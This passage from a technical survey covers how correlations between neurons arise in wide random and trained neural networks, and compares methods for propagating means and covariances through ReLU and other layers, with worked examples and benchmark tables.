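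The first-order correction is thus proportional to L/n, the ratio of depth to width. Hanin finds the same ratio for tanh and similar functions, where the covariance between the squares of two pre-activations is about 2L/(3n) times the squared variance. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, based on research with Hanin, use the ratio to distinguish three regimes. When L/n tends to zero, neurons do not interact. When it is small, they interact weakly enough that the effects can be calculated. When it is much larger than 1, networks drawn from the same distribution differ so much that no average describes them.

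An average over networks can mislead even about a typical network. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, treats the logarithm of the distance between two inputs as a random walk through the layers. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average stays the same, but the squared distance typically shrinks by about 1% every two layers. A few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the average up. For tanh networks of width 64 at the infinite-width edge of chaos, with σ_b² = 0.05, a small squared distance typically falls to about 8% of its starting value over 96 layers. Caesar finds that preserving the typical distance requires increasing σ_w² by about 8/n, where n is the width. In shallow networks the average and typical distances differ little, so the average over weights is a reasonable guide to a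 single network.

### One given network, random inputs

Let x and x′ be independent random inputs and z a neuron's pre-activation. For fixed weights, the average of z(x)z(x′) is E[z]² because the inputs are independent. Averaged over weights, it is also cq, where c is the correlation between z(x) and z(x′) and q is the mean square of z. So a fraction c of the mean square comes from the neuron's average over inputs, and the remaining 1 − c is its variance. In a wide ReLU network without biases and with independent Gaussian inputs, the variance makes up 100%, 68%, 51% and 40% of the mean square in the first four layers.

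Suppose the inputs are n independent standard normals and the first-layer weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n. The covariance of two neurons' pre-activations over inputs is then the dot product of their weight vectors. Each of the n products in that sum has mean zero and variance 1/n², so the covariance has variance 1/n and a typical size of 1/√n. Each neuron's variance is the sum of its squared weights, which is close to 1 for large n, so the typical correlation is also about 1/√n, or 0.032 at a width of 1,000. The covariance averages to zero over draws of the weights, which is why it vanishes from the mean-field recursions, but in any given network it is a fixed number that is almost never zero.

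Wu and colleagues give the same order of magnitude, 1/√n, for the typical covariance between different neurons in a random network of any fixed depth. This order persists from layer to layer because, when weights have variance 1/n, the typical covariance in the next layer is 1/n times the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the current covariance matrix. The n variances on the diagonal contribute about n to that sum. The n² covariances, each with a square of about 1/n, also contribute about n. The square root is therefore of order √n, and the new covariances are again of order 1/√n.

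Each layer still adds some correlation. In a network with no nonlinearity, the average squared correlation is about 1/n after one layer, 2/n after two and L/n after L, so the ratio of depth to width appears here too. A ReLU slows this growth because it weakens correlations. If the pre-activations have mean zero, it reduces a small correlation between them to about 73% of its original size. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the errors of their estimators, which use the 1/√n scaling, are bounded by powers of L/n.

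### What the small covariances add up to

For a single neuron in the next layer, the cross terms between activations nearly cancel. Suppose 1,000 activations have variance 1 and typical correlations of 0.032, and the neuron's weights are independent with variance 1/1,000. The individual variances contribute about 1 to the variance of the neuron's pre-activation. The 999,000 cross terms have random signs, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation √(2/1,000) = 0.045. Variance propagation omits these terms, so it is typically off by about 4.5% in the variance and 2% in the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 2% higher than the estimate, the Gaussian probability of exceeding four estimated standard deviations is about 1.4 times the estimated probability.

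Adding up all the neurons in a layer with equal weights can give a larger error. If two mean-zero, unit-variance pre-activations have a small correlation ρ, their ReLU outputs have a covariance of approximately

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π).

The first term has a random sign, so it sums to about ±11 over all pairs in a layer of 1,000 neurons. The second term is always positive and adds about 999,000 × 0.001/12.57 = 80, since ρ² averages 1/1,000. The individual variances add up to 341, so the true variance of the sum is about 420, and the estimate that assumes independence is 19% too low. Widening the layer does not reduce this percentage error, because the second term's total and the individual variances both grow in proportion to the width n.

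The extra 80 comes from the length of the input vector. An unusually long input makes every pre-activation larger in magnitude, so the activations after the ReLU rise together across the layer. This shared increase has little effect on a next-layer neuron with random weights, because the contributions from its positive and negative weights nearly cancel. If most of the neuron's weights are positive, much less of the increase cancels.

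A correlation of 0.032 is three times the 0.01 that made the estimate badly wrong for 1,000 equally weighted activations. The estimate stays accurate in a random network only because the cross terms have random signs. The table compares three weighted sums of 1,000 unit-variance variables with typical correlations of this size. The squared weights in each sum add up to 1,000, so the variance estimate that assumes independence is 1,000.

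| Correlations and weights | True variance of the sum |
|---|---|
| Random network, weights chosen independently of the correlations | 1,000, give or take 45 |
| Random network, weights chosen to maximize the variance | about 4,000 |
| Every correlation equal to +0.032, equal weights | about 32,600 |

The first two rows describe the first-layer pre-activations of the same random network. The limit of 4,000 follows from a standard result about random matrices, that the largest eigenvalue of this covariance matrix is close to 4. So independence can fail by a factor of four for a neuron whose weights depend on the covariances, even when the first layer is unchanged. The last row could not come from a layer with independent random weights and independent inputs, because it requires something that all the neurons share.

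### The premises

For random inputs, the argument relies on four conditions:

- The weights within a layer are independent draws with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n.
- They are also independent of the weights in earlier layers, and therefore of the activations they multiply and the covariances between those activations.
- The layers are wide, and the variance of the inputs is spread over many directions.
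- The depth is small compared with the width.

The theory usually fixes the input, so the condition on the inputs is easy to overlook. If 1,000 pixel values vary in only 10 independent directions, with equal variance in each, the typical correlation between two first-layer neurons is 1/√10, or about 0.32, even in a wide layer with random weights. Natural images are closer to this case than to independent noise because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

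Training adjusts all the weights together to fit the same data, so neither kind of independence is guaranteed afterwards. Roberts and Yaida point out that the infinite-width limit removes the correlations between neurons that training amplifies when a network learns features. In that limit, the hidden layers keep the representations they had at initialization. Hanin notes, however, that other ways of scaling the initial weights allow infinitely wide networks to learn features.

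In a random network, omitting the cross terms would make the variance estimate too high about as often as too low. Shekhovtsov and colleagues found that the estimate was consistently too low in their trained nine-layer network.

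## How training creates correlated features, 2017 to 2026

The theory of wide random networks relies on an independence assumption that is false even before training begins. Training requires gradients, which measure how the error would change if each activation or weight changed slightly. The backward pass computes them starting from the output and reuses the forward pass's weight matrices with their rows and columns swapped, so the gradients depend on the same weights that produced the activations.

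Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, ignored this dependence. They calculated the size of gradients as if the backward pass used fresh random weights, and as if the gradient at a layer were independent of the activations feeding into it. This is the gradient independence assumption. Schoenholz and colleagues had used the fresh weights a year earlier. Yang and Schoenholz acknowledge that the assumption is not true "a priori", because gradients depend on the slopes of the nonlinearities in later layers, and those slopes depend on the activations. But they report that it holds very well in practice.

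Suppose 1,000 activations x with mean square 1 enter a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons whose weights have variance 1/1,000. Each pre-activation zᵢ is then roughly standard normal. If the output is Σ vᵢ ReLU(zᵢ), the dot product of x with the output's gradient with respect to x equals the output. When each vᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, this dot product has mean 0 and standard deviation √500 = 22.4. Using freshly sampled weights in the backward pass gives the same mean and standard deviation. But if every vᵢ is +1, the true dot product is about 399, while fresh weights still give a mean of 0.

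*Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, 2019) proves that the assumption gives correct results in the infinite-width limit for most standard architectures. The main conditions are that the output weights have mean zero, as in the first case above, and that the forward pass does not use the transpose of any weight matrix. The proof does not cover batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of inputs. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) uses the assumption there anyway and reports excellent agreement with simulations.

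All of this concerns random weights. The first update makes the weights depend on the data.

### Alignment between weights and activations

A gradient step changes the weight from activation j to neuron i by the product of the learning rate, the gradient with respect to neuron i's pre-activation, and activation j. The change in a neuron's weights is therefore a multiple of the activation vector from that step. If the same input appears again, this change adds that multiple of Σ aⱼ² to the pre-activation. Every term in the sum is positive, so the sum grows like n, the number of inputs to the neuron. The random initial weights contribute terms of either sign, which mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n. Similar inputs produce similar activations, so the change also contributes strongly to their pre-activations. Researchers call this relationship between weights and activations alignment.

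Even slight alignment has a large effect in a wide layer. The sum of 10,000 products, each of size 1/100 and with a random sign, has mean 0 and variance 10,000 × (1/100)² = 1, so its standard deviation is 1. If 51% of the products are positive, they outnumber the negative ones by 200, and the sum shifts by 200/100 = 2. With a million products of size 1/1,000, the standard deviation is still 1, but the same 51% shifts the sum by 20.

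A shift that is the same for every input changes only the mean, which even mean propagation could capture. The variance changes when the shift depends on the input. Suppose 51% of the products are positive on the half of inputs that contain some feature, and 49% are positive on the other half. The sum is then centred on +2 or −2, with a standard deviation of about 1 around each, and its overall variance is 1 + 4 = 5. Variance propagation gives 1, so a correlation of only 0.0004 between each pair of products makes it wrong by a factor of five. The chance that the sum exceeds 4 is about 1.1%, roughly 360 times the chance under a Gaussian with variance 1.

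Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, measured the alignment between weights and activations in transformer language models during training. They divided the root-mean-square size of a layer's output by the root-mean-square sizes of its weights and its inputs, and expressed the result as a power of the number of inputs. The exponent is 0.5 when weights and activations are unrelated and 1 when they are fully aligned. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the output is 5.3 times as large as it would be without alignment if the exponent is 0.7, 12 times as large if it is 0.8, and 28 times as large if it is 0.9.

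In models with 1.9 billion parameters, the exponents started at 0.5, as expected, and then rose. In the MLP layers they never exceeded 0.8. In the final layer, which produces the scores for the next token, they peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under two common ways of scaling a network with its width, and above 0.9 under two others. The exponents reached those highest values early in training and then fell. Everett and colleagues suggest that a sum of many updates may be less aligned with the data than each individual update was. These figures are for the Adam training algorithm. Measurements with plain gradient descent were unstable and hard to interpret.

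Everett and colleagues' learning-rate experiments also suggest strong alignment. If updates are fully aligned, the learning rate has to fall faster as the network's width n grows, by an extra factor of √n for most layers. When they scaled Adam's learning rates as if there were no alignment, the best setting still fell roughly as n^−0.6 in three of the four schemes. When they assumed full alignment, it hardly changed with width. They caution that other instabilities in transformers, such as growing attention scores, could produce the same pattern.

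Exponents well above 0.5 rule out the premise that trained weights are independent of the activations they multiply. But the exponents do not directly measure the error of variance propagation, because they are computed from whole activations, including their average across inputs. Weights aligned with that average would raise the exponent without adding any variance.

### What one gradient step does

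Nobody can yet calculate how correlations develop over the full training of a large network, but one gradient step in a network with one hidden layer is simple enough to analyze. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) started with random weights in both layers, took one gradient step on the hidden layer, then refitted the output weights on new data. The inputs were independent standard Gaussians, and the number of training examples, the input dimension d and the number of neurons N all grew in proportion.

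The gradient for neuron i's input weights is the average, over the training examples, of the product of four factors: the prediction error, the neuron's output weight aᵢ, the slope of the nonlinearity, and the input x. At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero, so the error is approximately the label y. The slope varies between examples, but to a first approximation it can be replaced by its average. The gradient is then a constant times aᵢ times the average of yx. That average is the same vector for every neuron, so all the neurons' input weights move along the same line and differ only in distance and direction.

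Ba and colleagues prove that the gradient matrix is close to a rank-one matrix, with a relative error of order (log n)²/√n for n training examples. The new weight matrix is therefore approximately the old random one plus a rank-one matrix, which they call a spike. The spike's direction correlates with the linear part of the function the network is learning.

A small gradient step adds only a tiny correlation to each pair of pre-activations, but together these correlations can greatly increase the variance of a weighted sum. Suppose N and d are both 10,000, the initial weight vectors have length about 1, the squares of the output weights aᵢ add up to 1, and the spike has size 2. Each neuron's weight vector then moves by only about 0.02. The step adds a correlation of about 0.0004 to a typical pair of pre-activations, compared with about 0.01 from the random initial weights. But each added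 correlation has the same sign as the product of the pair's output weights, so the added correlations all increase the variance of the sum of the pre-activations weighted by aᵢ. The cross terms contribute 4 to this variance, for a total of 5, while variance propagation gives 1. One gradient step is therefore enough to produce the same numbers as in the example with 51% positive products.

After steps of this size, the features are correlated, but one can still treat them as Gaussian when calculating the network's average squared error. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) defines a Gaussian equivalence property, which holds when the weighted sums that determine a network's error become jointly Gaussian in the limit, with the same means and covariances as before. Ba and colleagues prove a version for trained features, in which replacing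 each neuron's output with a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise leaves the refitted network's average squared error unchanged in the limit. Their theorem covers any fixed number of small steps. It requires separate data for the two layers, a target function that depends on one direction of the input, and an odd activation function, one with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh.

In simulations, the prediction stayed accurate for 50 small training steps, but it could fail when the hidden layer was trained for longer. The theorem also covers only an average error, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for rare outputs.

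As long as the Gaussian equivalence holds, the network can do no better than the best linear function of the input. In this setting, a network that learns anything nonlinear must therefore have features that are not equivalent to Gaussians.

### Larger steps and more spikes

In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) let the step size grow as n to the power α, where n is the number of training examples. For α between 0 and 1/4, the matrix of hidden activations gains one spike, proportional to the input's projection κ on the shared direction. Between 1/4 and 1/3 it gains a second, proportional to κ², and between 1/3 and 3/8 a third, proportional to κ³.

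The thresholds come from expanding the nonlinearity in powers of the small change to each pre-activation. Relative to the original random activations, the κ^k term has size n^(kα − (k − 1)/2). This grows with n only if α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k), which is 0 for k = 1, 1/4 for k = 2 and 1/3 for k = 3. Moniri and colleagues tested α = 0.29 (a step size of about 7.4) with 1,000 training examples, 500 neurons and 300-dimensional inputs. Two spikes appeared, aligned with κ and κ² as predicted.

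The κ² spike changes the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. If κ is Gaussian, κ² is skewed, and every neuron that shares κ² inherits some of the skew. Summing many neurons does not remove this skew, because they have it in common.

The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, a target that depends on one direction, and an activation function with mean zero and a nonzero linear part. A ReLU minus a constant qualifies. Moniri and colleagues left the case α = 1/2 open because the number of spikes grows without limit as α approaches 1/2. At α = 1/2, the step changes each neuron's weight vector by about its original length.

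### Conditioning on the shared direction

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, took up steps of this largest size. Instead of counting spikes, they condition on κ, which means treating its value as known. In their model the pre-activation of neuron i is wᵢ·x + rκ, where wᵢ is random and r is the strength of the spike. Once κ is known, the term rκ is a constant, and only the random part varies between neurons. Each neuron's output then behaves like

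μ₀(κ) + μ₁(κ) wᵢ·x + μ₂(κ) × independent Gaussian noise,

where the three coefficients are averages over a Gaussian whose mean depends on κ. Across all inputs the features are neither independent nor Gaussian, but among inputs with the same κ they are again close to the features of a random network.

A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons shows how much this helps, although Cui and colleagues assume an odd activation function and ReLU is not odd. Let each pre-activation be gᵢ + κ, where κ and all the gᵢ are independent standard normals. Each pre-activation has variance 2, so each neuron's output has mean 0.564 and variance 0.682. Variance propagation gives the sum of the outputs a mean of 564 and a standard deviation of √682 ≈ 26.

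The mean is right, but the standard deviation is about 20 times too small. Any two pre-activations have a correlation of 1/2, and the product of their ReLU outputs averages 0.609. The covariance of two outputs is therefore 0.609 − 0.564² = 0.291. The covariances of the 999,000 ordered pairs raise the variance of the sum from 682 to about 291,000, so the standard deviation is about 540.

If we fix κ first, the outputs are independent and variance propagation is exact:

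| Value of κ | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 399 | 18 |
| 2 | 2,008 | 31 |

Averaging over the distribution of κ then gives the correct variance and shape for the distribution of the sum across all inputs. A single Gaussian with mean 564 and standard deviation 540 gives a 15% probability of negative values, although a sum of ReLU outputs can't be negative. It also gives a 0.4% probability of exceeding 2,008. The true probability is about 2.3%, since the sum exceeds 2,008 roughly when κ exceeds 2.

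Cui and colleagues claim only that refitting the output weights gives the same average squared error in the limit, as in the theorem for small steps. This is narrower than a full description of the features. They treat the part of the gradient outside the spike as random, which ignores any structure it may have. Their formula for the error relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the formula agrees closely with their simulations.

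The conditional equivalence builds on a theorem by Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023). *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends it to inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, which requires conditioning on the cluster as well as the projection. Such a mixture is a more realistic model of data, though still far from images or text.

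Conditioning on a single number works because one training step creates a single shared direction. Dandi and colleagues prove that a network can learn only one direction of the target function in one step if the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension. With more steps, each on fresh data, the network can learn further directions if each is linearly connected to those it has already learned. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, the network learns x₁ in the first step. Once x₁ is known, x₁x₂ is a linear function of x₂, so the network can learn x₂ in the second step. For x₁ + x₂x₃, the network learns x₁ but can't learn x₂ or x₃ in any fixed number of steps, because knowing x₁ doesn't make x₂x₃ linear in either variable.

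The number of directions to condition on can therefore grow during training. If we evaluate the layer at 20 values along each direction, one direction takes 20 calculations and five take 3.2 million. We would also have to find the directions first, which some estimators from 2026 avoid by taking the learned structure as an input.

### Tests with synthetic activations in GPT-2

Experiments on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, test whether the features inside a trained transformer combine independently. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. The weights are called latents, and most are zero on any given token. If the latents were independent, one could build a realistic activation vector by drawing each latent separately and adding up the directions, each scaled by its latent.

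Giglemiani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built synthetic activations in three ways. They started from a real activation vector and noted which latents were active and how strongly. In the simplest version, they gave the same strengths to latents chosen at random. In the second, they chose replacements that are active about as often as the originals. In the third, they also reproduced geometric properties of the originals, in particular the angles between the active latents' directions.

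They then compared how the model responded when they gradually changed each vector. Small changes to a real activation usually barely affect the model's final layer, but beyond this plateau the effect rises sharply. The synthetic vectors behaved much like real ones only when the procedure controlled for both the frequencies and the angles, and even then their plateaus were less pronounced. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents" without internal structure.

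This is good but indirect evidence that the latents are not independent. The experiment measures the model's sensitivity to changes, not the error in an estimated mean or variance. The latents also come from an autoencoder that reconstructs activations imperfectly, which could account for some of the missing structure.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) provides evidence specifically about covariances. Researchers often test whether a direction matters by moving an activation along it and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. They compare the result with random directions, and the simplest choice is isotropic, meaning equally likely to point anywhere. The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders looked pathological by this comparison, because they changed the model's predictions far more than random changes of the same length.

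Lee and Heimersheim instead compared the errors with random directions that match the covariance of real activations, and the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Isotropic directions are a poor comparison when a few directions carry much of the variance. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output, has 768 coordinates. If ten directions carried half of the variance, an isotropic change would put on average 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length into those ten, while a change with matched covariance would put half of it there.

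## Keeping the covariances, 2018 to 2026

Covariance propagation computes the missing cross terms. It carries the mean vector and full covariance matrix of each layer, and treats the layer's pre-activations as jointly Gaussian. The mean and covariance are easy to propagate through the linear part of a layer, so the published methods differ mainly in how they handle the nonlinearity.

### The linear step

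Suppose a layer's inputs have mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ, and the layer has weight matrix W and bias b. The pre-activations have mean Wm + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each diagonal entry of WΣWᵀ is the variance of one neuron's pre-activation, including the terms from covariances between inputs. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance between two neurons' pre-activations. Both formulas are exact for any input distribution.

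### The nonlinear step

The next layer needs the covariances of the outputs. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, express them as a series. If neurons i and j have jointly Gaussian pre-activations with standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ and correlation ρ, their outputs zᵢ and zⱼ have covariance

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σₖ (ρᵏ/k!) (σᵢᵏ Dₖ,ᵢ) (σⱼᵏ Dₖ,ⱼ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

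Here Dₖ,ᵢ is the k-th derivative of neuron i's mean output with respect to its mean pre-activation μᵢ.

The series can be understood as a Taylor expansion around c = 0, where c is the covariance of the two pre-activations. For Gaussian variables, differentiating E[g(yᵢ)g(yⱼ)] with respect to c gives E[g′(yᵢ)g′(yⱼ)], and each further derivative differentiates both functions again. At c = 0 the pre-activations are independent, so each of these averages splits into a product of two averages. The average of the k-th derivative of g is Dₖ, because raising the mean of y has the same effect as shifting g. The k = 0 term would be E[zᵢ]E[zⱼ], the estimate under the presumption of independence, and the remaining terms add up to the covariance of zᵢ and zⱼ.

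For a ReLU, the derivative of the mean output is Φ(μ/σ), the probability that the neuron is active. The first term of the series is therefore the covariance of the pre-activations multiplied by both neurons' probabilities of being active.

Suppose the pre-activations are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The derivatives of the mean output are D₁ = Φ(0) = 0.5, D₂ = φ(0) = 0.399, D₃ = 0 and D₄ = −0.399. The first two terms give

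ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) = 0.1250 + 0.0199 = 0.1449.

The third term is zero and the fourth adds ρ⁴/(48π) = 0.0004, for a total of 0.1453.

That already agrees with the exact covariance to four decimal places. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, give a formula for two ReLUs that needs no series. For standard normal pre-activations it reduces to

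E[zᵢzⱼ] = (1 − ρ²) φ₂ + ρΦ₂,

where φ₂ is the height of the joint bell curve at the origin and Φ₂ is the probability that both pre-activations are positive. At ρ = 0.5 these are 0.1838 and 1/3, so E[zᵢzⱼ] = 0.75 × 0.1838 + 0.5 × 0.3333 = 0.3045. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.399² = 0.1592, gives 0.1453.

Keeping the covariance also removes the error for two ReLU neurons that receive the same standard normal input. Their correlation is 1, so the series for their covariance adds up to the variance of a single output, 0.341. This gives the correct variance both for a neuron that subtracts one output from the other, 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.341 = 0, and for a neuron that adds them, 4 × 0.341 = 1.36.

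Truncating the series can bring back a little of the error. With four terms the covariance is 0.336, so if the variances come from the exact formula, the difference has variance 0.009 instead of 0. The ReLU of that difference would have an estimated mean of 0.04, compared with 0.33 under variance propagation and a true value of 0. Using the same four terms for the variances would make the errors cancel.

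### What each version approximates

Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem published an early method that keeps covariances in ReLU networks in 2018, to measure how easily noise causes an image classifier to make errors. According to Wright and colleagues, the method approximates the network by a piecewise-linear one and has an exact covariance formula only when the pre-activations have mean zero.

Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed deterministic variational inference to train Bayesian networks without the noise that sampling adds to the gradients. The method carries covariances through the network using approximate formulas for the ReLU and a step function. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, explain that the formulas come from expansions around two limiting cases, where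 the mean is zero or infinitely large.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) replaces each nonlinearity with its tangent line at the mean, as Postels and colleagues did. The covariance between two units then passes through their ReLUs unchanged if neither unit's mean is negative, and becomes zero otherwise. The estimated mean is the network's ordinary output at the mean input, which makes the method easy to apply to an already trained network. The method also works for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

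The table compares several of these rules for two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations have variance 1, correlation 0.5 and the same mean.

| Estimate of the output covariance | Mean −1 | Mean 0 | Mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.021 | 0.145 | 0.363 |
| Series, one term | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.354 |
| Series, two terms | 0.020 | 0.145 | 0.361 |
| Tangent line | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Formula for mean zero, used unchanged | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
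| Variance propagation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the same variance and correlation, Wright and colleagues measured the largest error over all means between −5 and 5. It was 0.116 for deterministic variational inference, 0.020 for one term of the series and 0.0004 for four terms.

Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for the ReLU, GELU (a smoothed ReLU common in transformers), sine and two other functions. They say no closed form was previously known for the covariance of two neurons in a hidden layer. This claim seems too strong for the ReLU, since Thompson and McCrory had published one in January 2026, and Kuang and Lin cite a 1990 statistics paper for another derivation.

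Kuang and Lin's formulas for residual layers are more clearly new. A residual layer adds its input to its output, so the covariance of the result also depends on the covariance between pre-activations and activations. For a ReLU, the covariance between a pre-activation and an activation equals the covariance of the two pre-activations times the probability that the neuron is active. For example, if x is standard normal, x + ReLU(x) has variance 1 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341. Without the last term, the estimate would be 1.341. When the skip spans several layers, Kuang and Lin carry the original input alongside the hidden activations in one larger vector. If the two have equal width, this doubles each dimension of the matrices, and dense multiplication takes about eight times as long.

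### Memory and time

A layer of width n needs an n-by-n covariance matrix. At four bytes per entry, this matrix takes 4 megabytes at a width of 1,000 and 400 megabytes at 10,000. The nonlinear step takes time proportional to n² for each term of the series. The linear step is slower because WΣWᵀ requires two matrix multiplications of about n³ operations each. An ordinary run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, so propagating the covariance takes roughly as much computation as running the network on 2n samples.

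At a width of 1,000, those 2,000 samples would estimate the output's mean to within about 2% of its standard deviation and, if the output is roughly Gaussian, its variance to within about 3%. Covariance propagation is therefore worth running for a single ordinary average only if it is more accurate than that.

Kuang and Lin timed their method on residual networks with three inputs. With 5 hidden layers of width 400, it took 88 milliseconds, while Monte Carlo with 65,536 samples took 1.79 seconds. With 20 hidden layers of width 100, it took 24 milliseconds, while Monte Carlo took 878 milliseconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, their method took as long as about 3,200 samples on the wide network and 1,800 on the deep one. Kuang and Lin say the advantage grows with the number of inputs because the computation Monte Carlo needs grows exponentially with dimension.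 But the error of a sampled mean depends only on the output's variance and the number of samples, so the computation can grow that fast only where the output's variance does.

The tangent-line method has a much better shortcut because it makes every layer linear. The output covariance is JΣJᵀ, where Σ is now the input covariance and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The method therefore doesn't need a covariance matrix for any hidden layer. Petersen and colleagues estimate that computing J takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer, so an image classifier with ten classes needs about ten.

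A method can also save computation by keeping only a few shared directions plus a separate variance for each neuron. If the shared part of Σ equals FFᵀ, where F has r columns, then W maps it to (WF)(WF)ᵀ, which takes about as much computation as r ordinary runs. The first term of the ReLU series only rescales the rows of F, so r columns still suffice. The second term squares each entry of the matrix and can require up to r(r + 1)/2 columns. The separate variances also create new covariances after the next weight matrix, which the method has to drop or approximate.

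Keeping only the covariances within blocks of neurons also saves memory, but it works badly when all the neurons' pre-activations share a term. The table shows this for the earlier layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons with the shared term κ, where the true standard deviation of the summed outputs is 540.

| What the estimate keeps | Numbers stored | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Variances only | 1,000 | 26 |
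| Covariances within ten blocks of 100 | 100,000 | 172 |
| One shared direction, first term of the series | 2,000 | 500 |
| All covariances | 1,000,000 | 540 |

The estimate with one shared direction again depends on knowing that direction in advance.

### Accuracy on random networks

Wright and colleagues tested their series on fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with random weights and 4 or 8 layers. They gave each network a Gaussian input with a random mean and covariance, ran 75,000 samples, and repeated this 200 times. The sampled variance averaged between 1.007 and 1.016 times the estimate. For the method of Bibi and colleagues, the ratio averaged between 1.07 and 1.22 and varied so much between cases that a single estimate could easily be off by a third.

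Kuang and Lin report the largest improvements in this literature. They tested 36 networks with three input distributions each and scored every method by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its Gaussian and the Gaussian with the true output mean and variance. This score ignores any error in the shape of the output distribution. When each input had a standard deviation of 10, the tangent-line method's divergence was typically 340 times as large as that of their method. Two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network at a few chosen points instead of random ones, typically had divergences 33 and 2,000 times as large as theirs.

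These factors depend as much on the competitors' errors as on the winner's accuracy. A tangent line approximates a network well only near the point where it touches, and most inputs with a standard deviation of 10 are far from that point. For the one-neuron network sin(x), the tangent line gives an output variance of 100 at that noise level, while the true variance is 0.5. Kuang and Lin's exact formulas also beat the tangent line in all 32 usable cases with a standard deviation of 0.1. But 20 of the 36 networks had random weights, and the other 16 were trained only to fit ten random data points. Such networks are unlikely to develop the shared features that make independence fail.

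### Accuracy on trained networks

Wright and colleagues tested their method on a trained convolutional classifier similar to LeNet, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise with a random covariance to a test image and compared their estimates for the ten class scores with samples. The sampled variance was on average between 1.001 and 1.009 times the estimate, so training did not visibly reduce the method's accuracy. With Bibi and colleagues' method, it was between 1.38 and 1.73 times the estimate. When Shekhovtsov and colleagues ran variance propagation on a trained LeNet with input noise, the sampled variance was 1.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. The networks and noise differed, so this comparison is only a rough measure of what the covariances contribute.

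Petersen and colleagues compared methods with and without covariances on the same trained networks. They trained ten small classifiers with four ReLU layers on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and added Gaussian noise to the inputs. The table gives the overlap between the estimated output distribution and the distribution of a million samples, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Noise standard deviation | Tangent line with covariances | Deterministic variational inference | Gaussian fitted to 100 samples | Tangent line, variances only | Variance propagation |
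|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Dropping the covariances is by far the largest source of error here. Some of the gap probably comes from the output layer, since an estimate without covariances can't match the joint distribution of three correlated class scores even if each variance is correct.

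The tangent line probably wins here, despite doing so badly in Kuang and Lin's tests, because the measure is different. Petersen and colleagues prove that, for one ReLU with a Gaussian input, the tangent line gives the Gaussian with the greatest possible overlap with the true output. If the input is standard normal, that Gaussian has mean 0, variance 1 and an overlap of 0.50. The Gaussian with the correct mean of 0.399 and variance of 0.341 has an overlap of only 0.46. So the tangent line can have the better overlap even though its mean is wrong and its variance is about three times too large. Kuang and Lin's score is the relevant one for estimating means and variances.

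The most realistic test used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 500 CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Petersen and colleagues measured the distance between the estimated and sampled class probabilities. At the weakest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the distance was 0.0007 for the tangent line with covariances and 0.0031 without them. At the strongest, 0.1, the distances were 0.037 and 0.049. Keeping the covariances therefore reduced the error by about three quarters at the weakest noise but only about a quarter at the strongest, presumably because the tangent line itself was then the main source of error.

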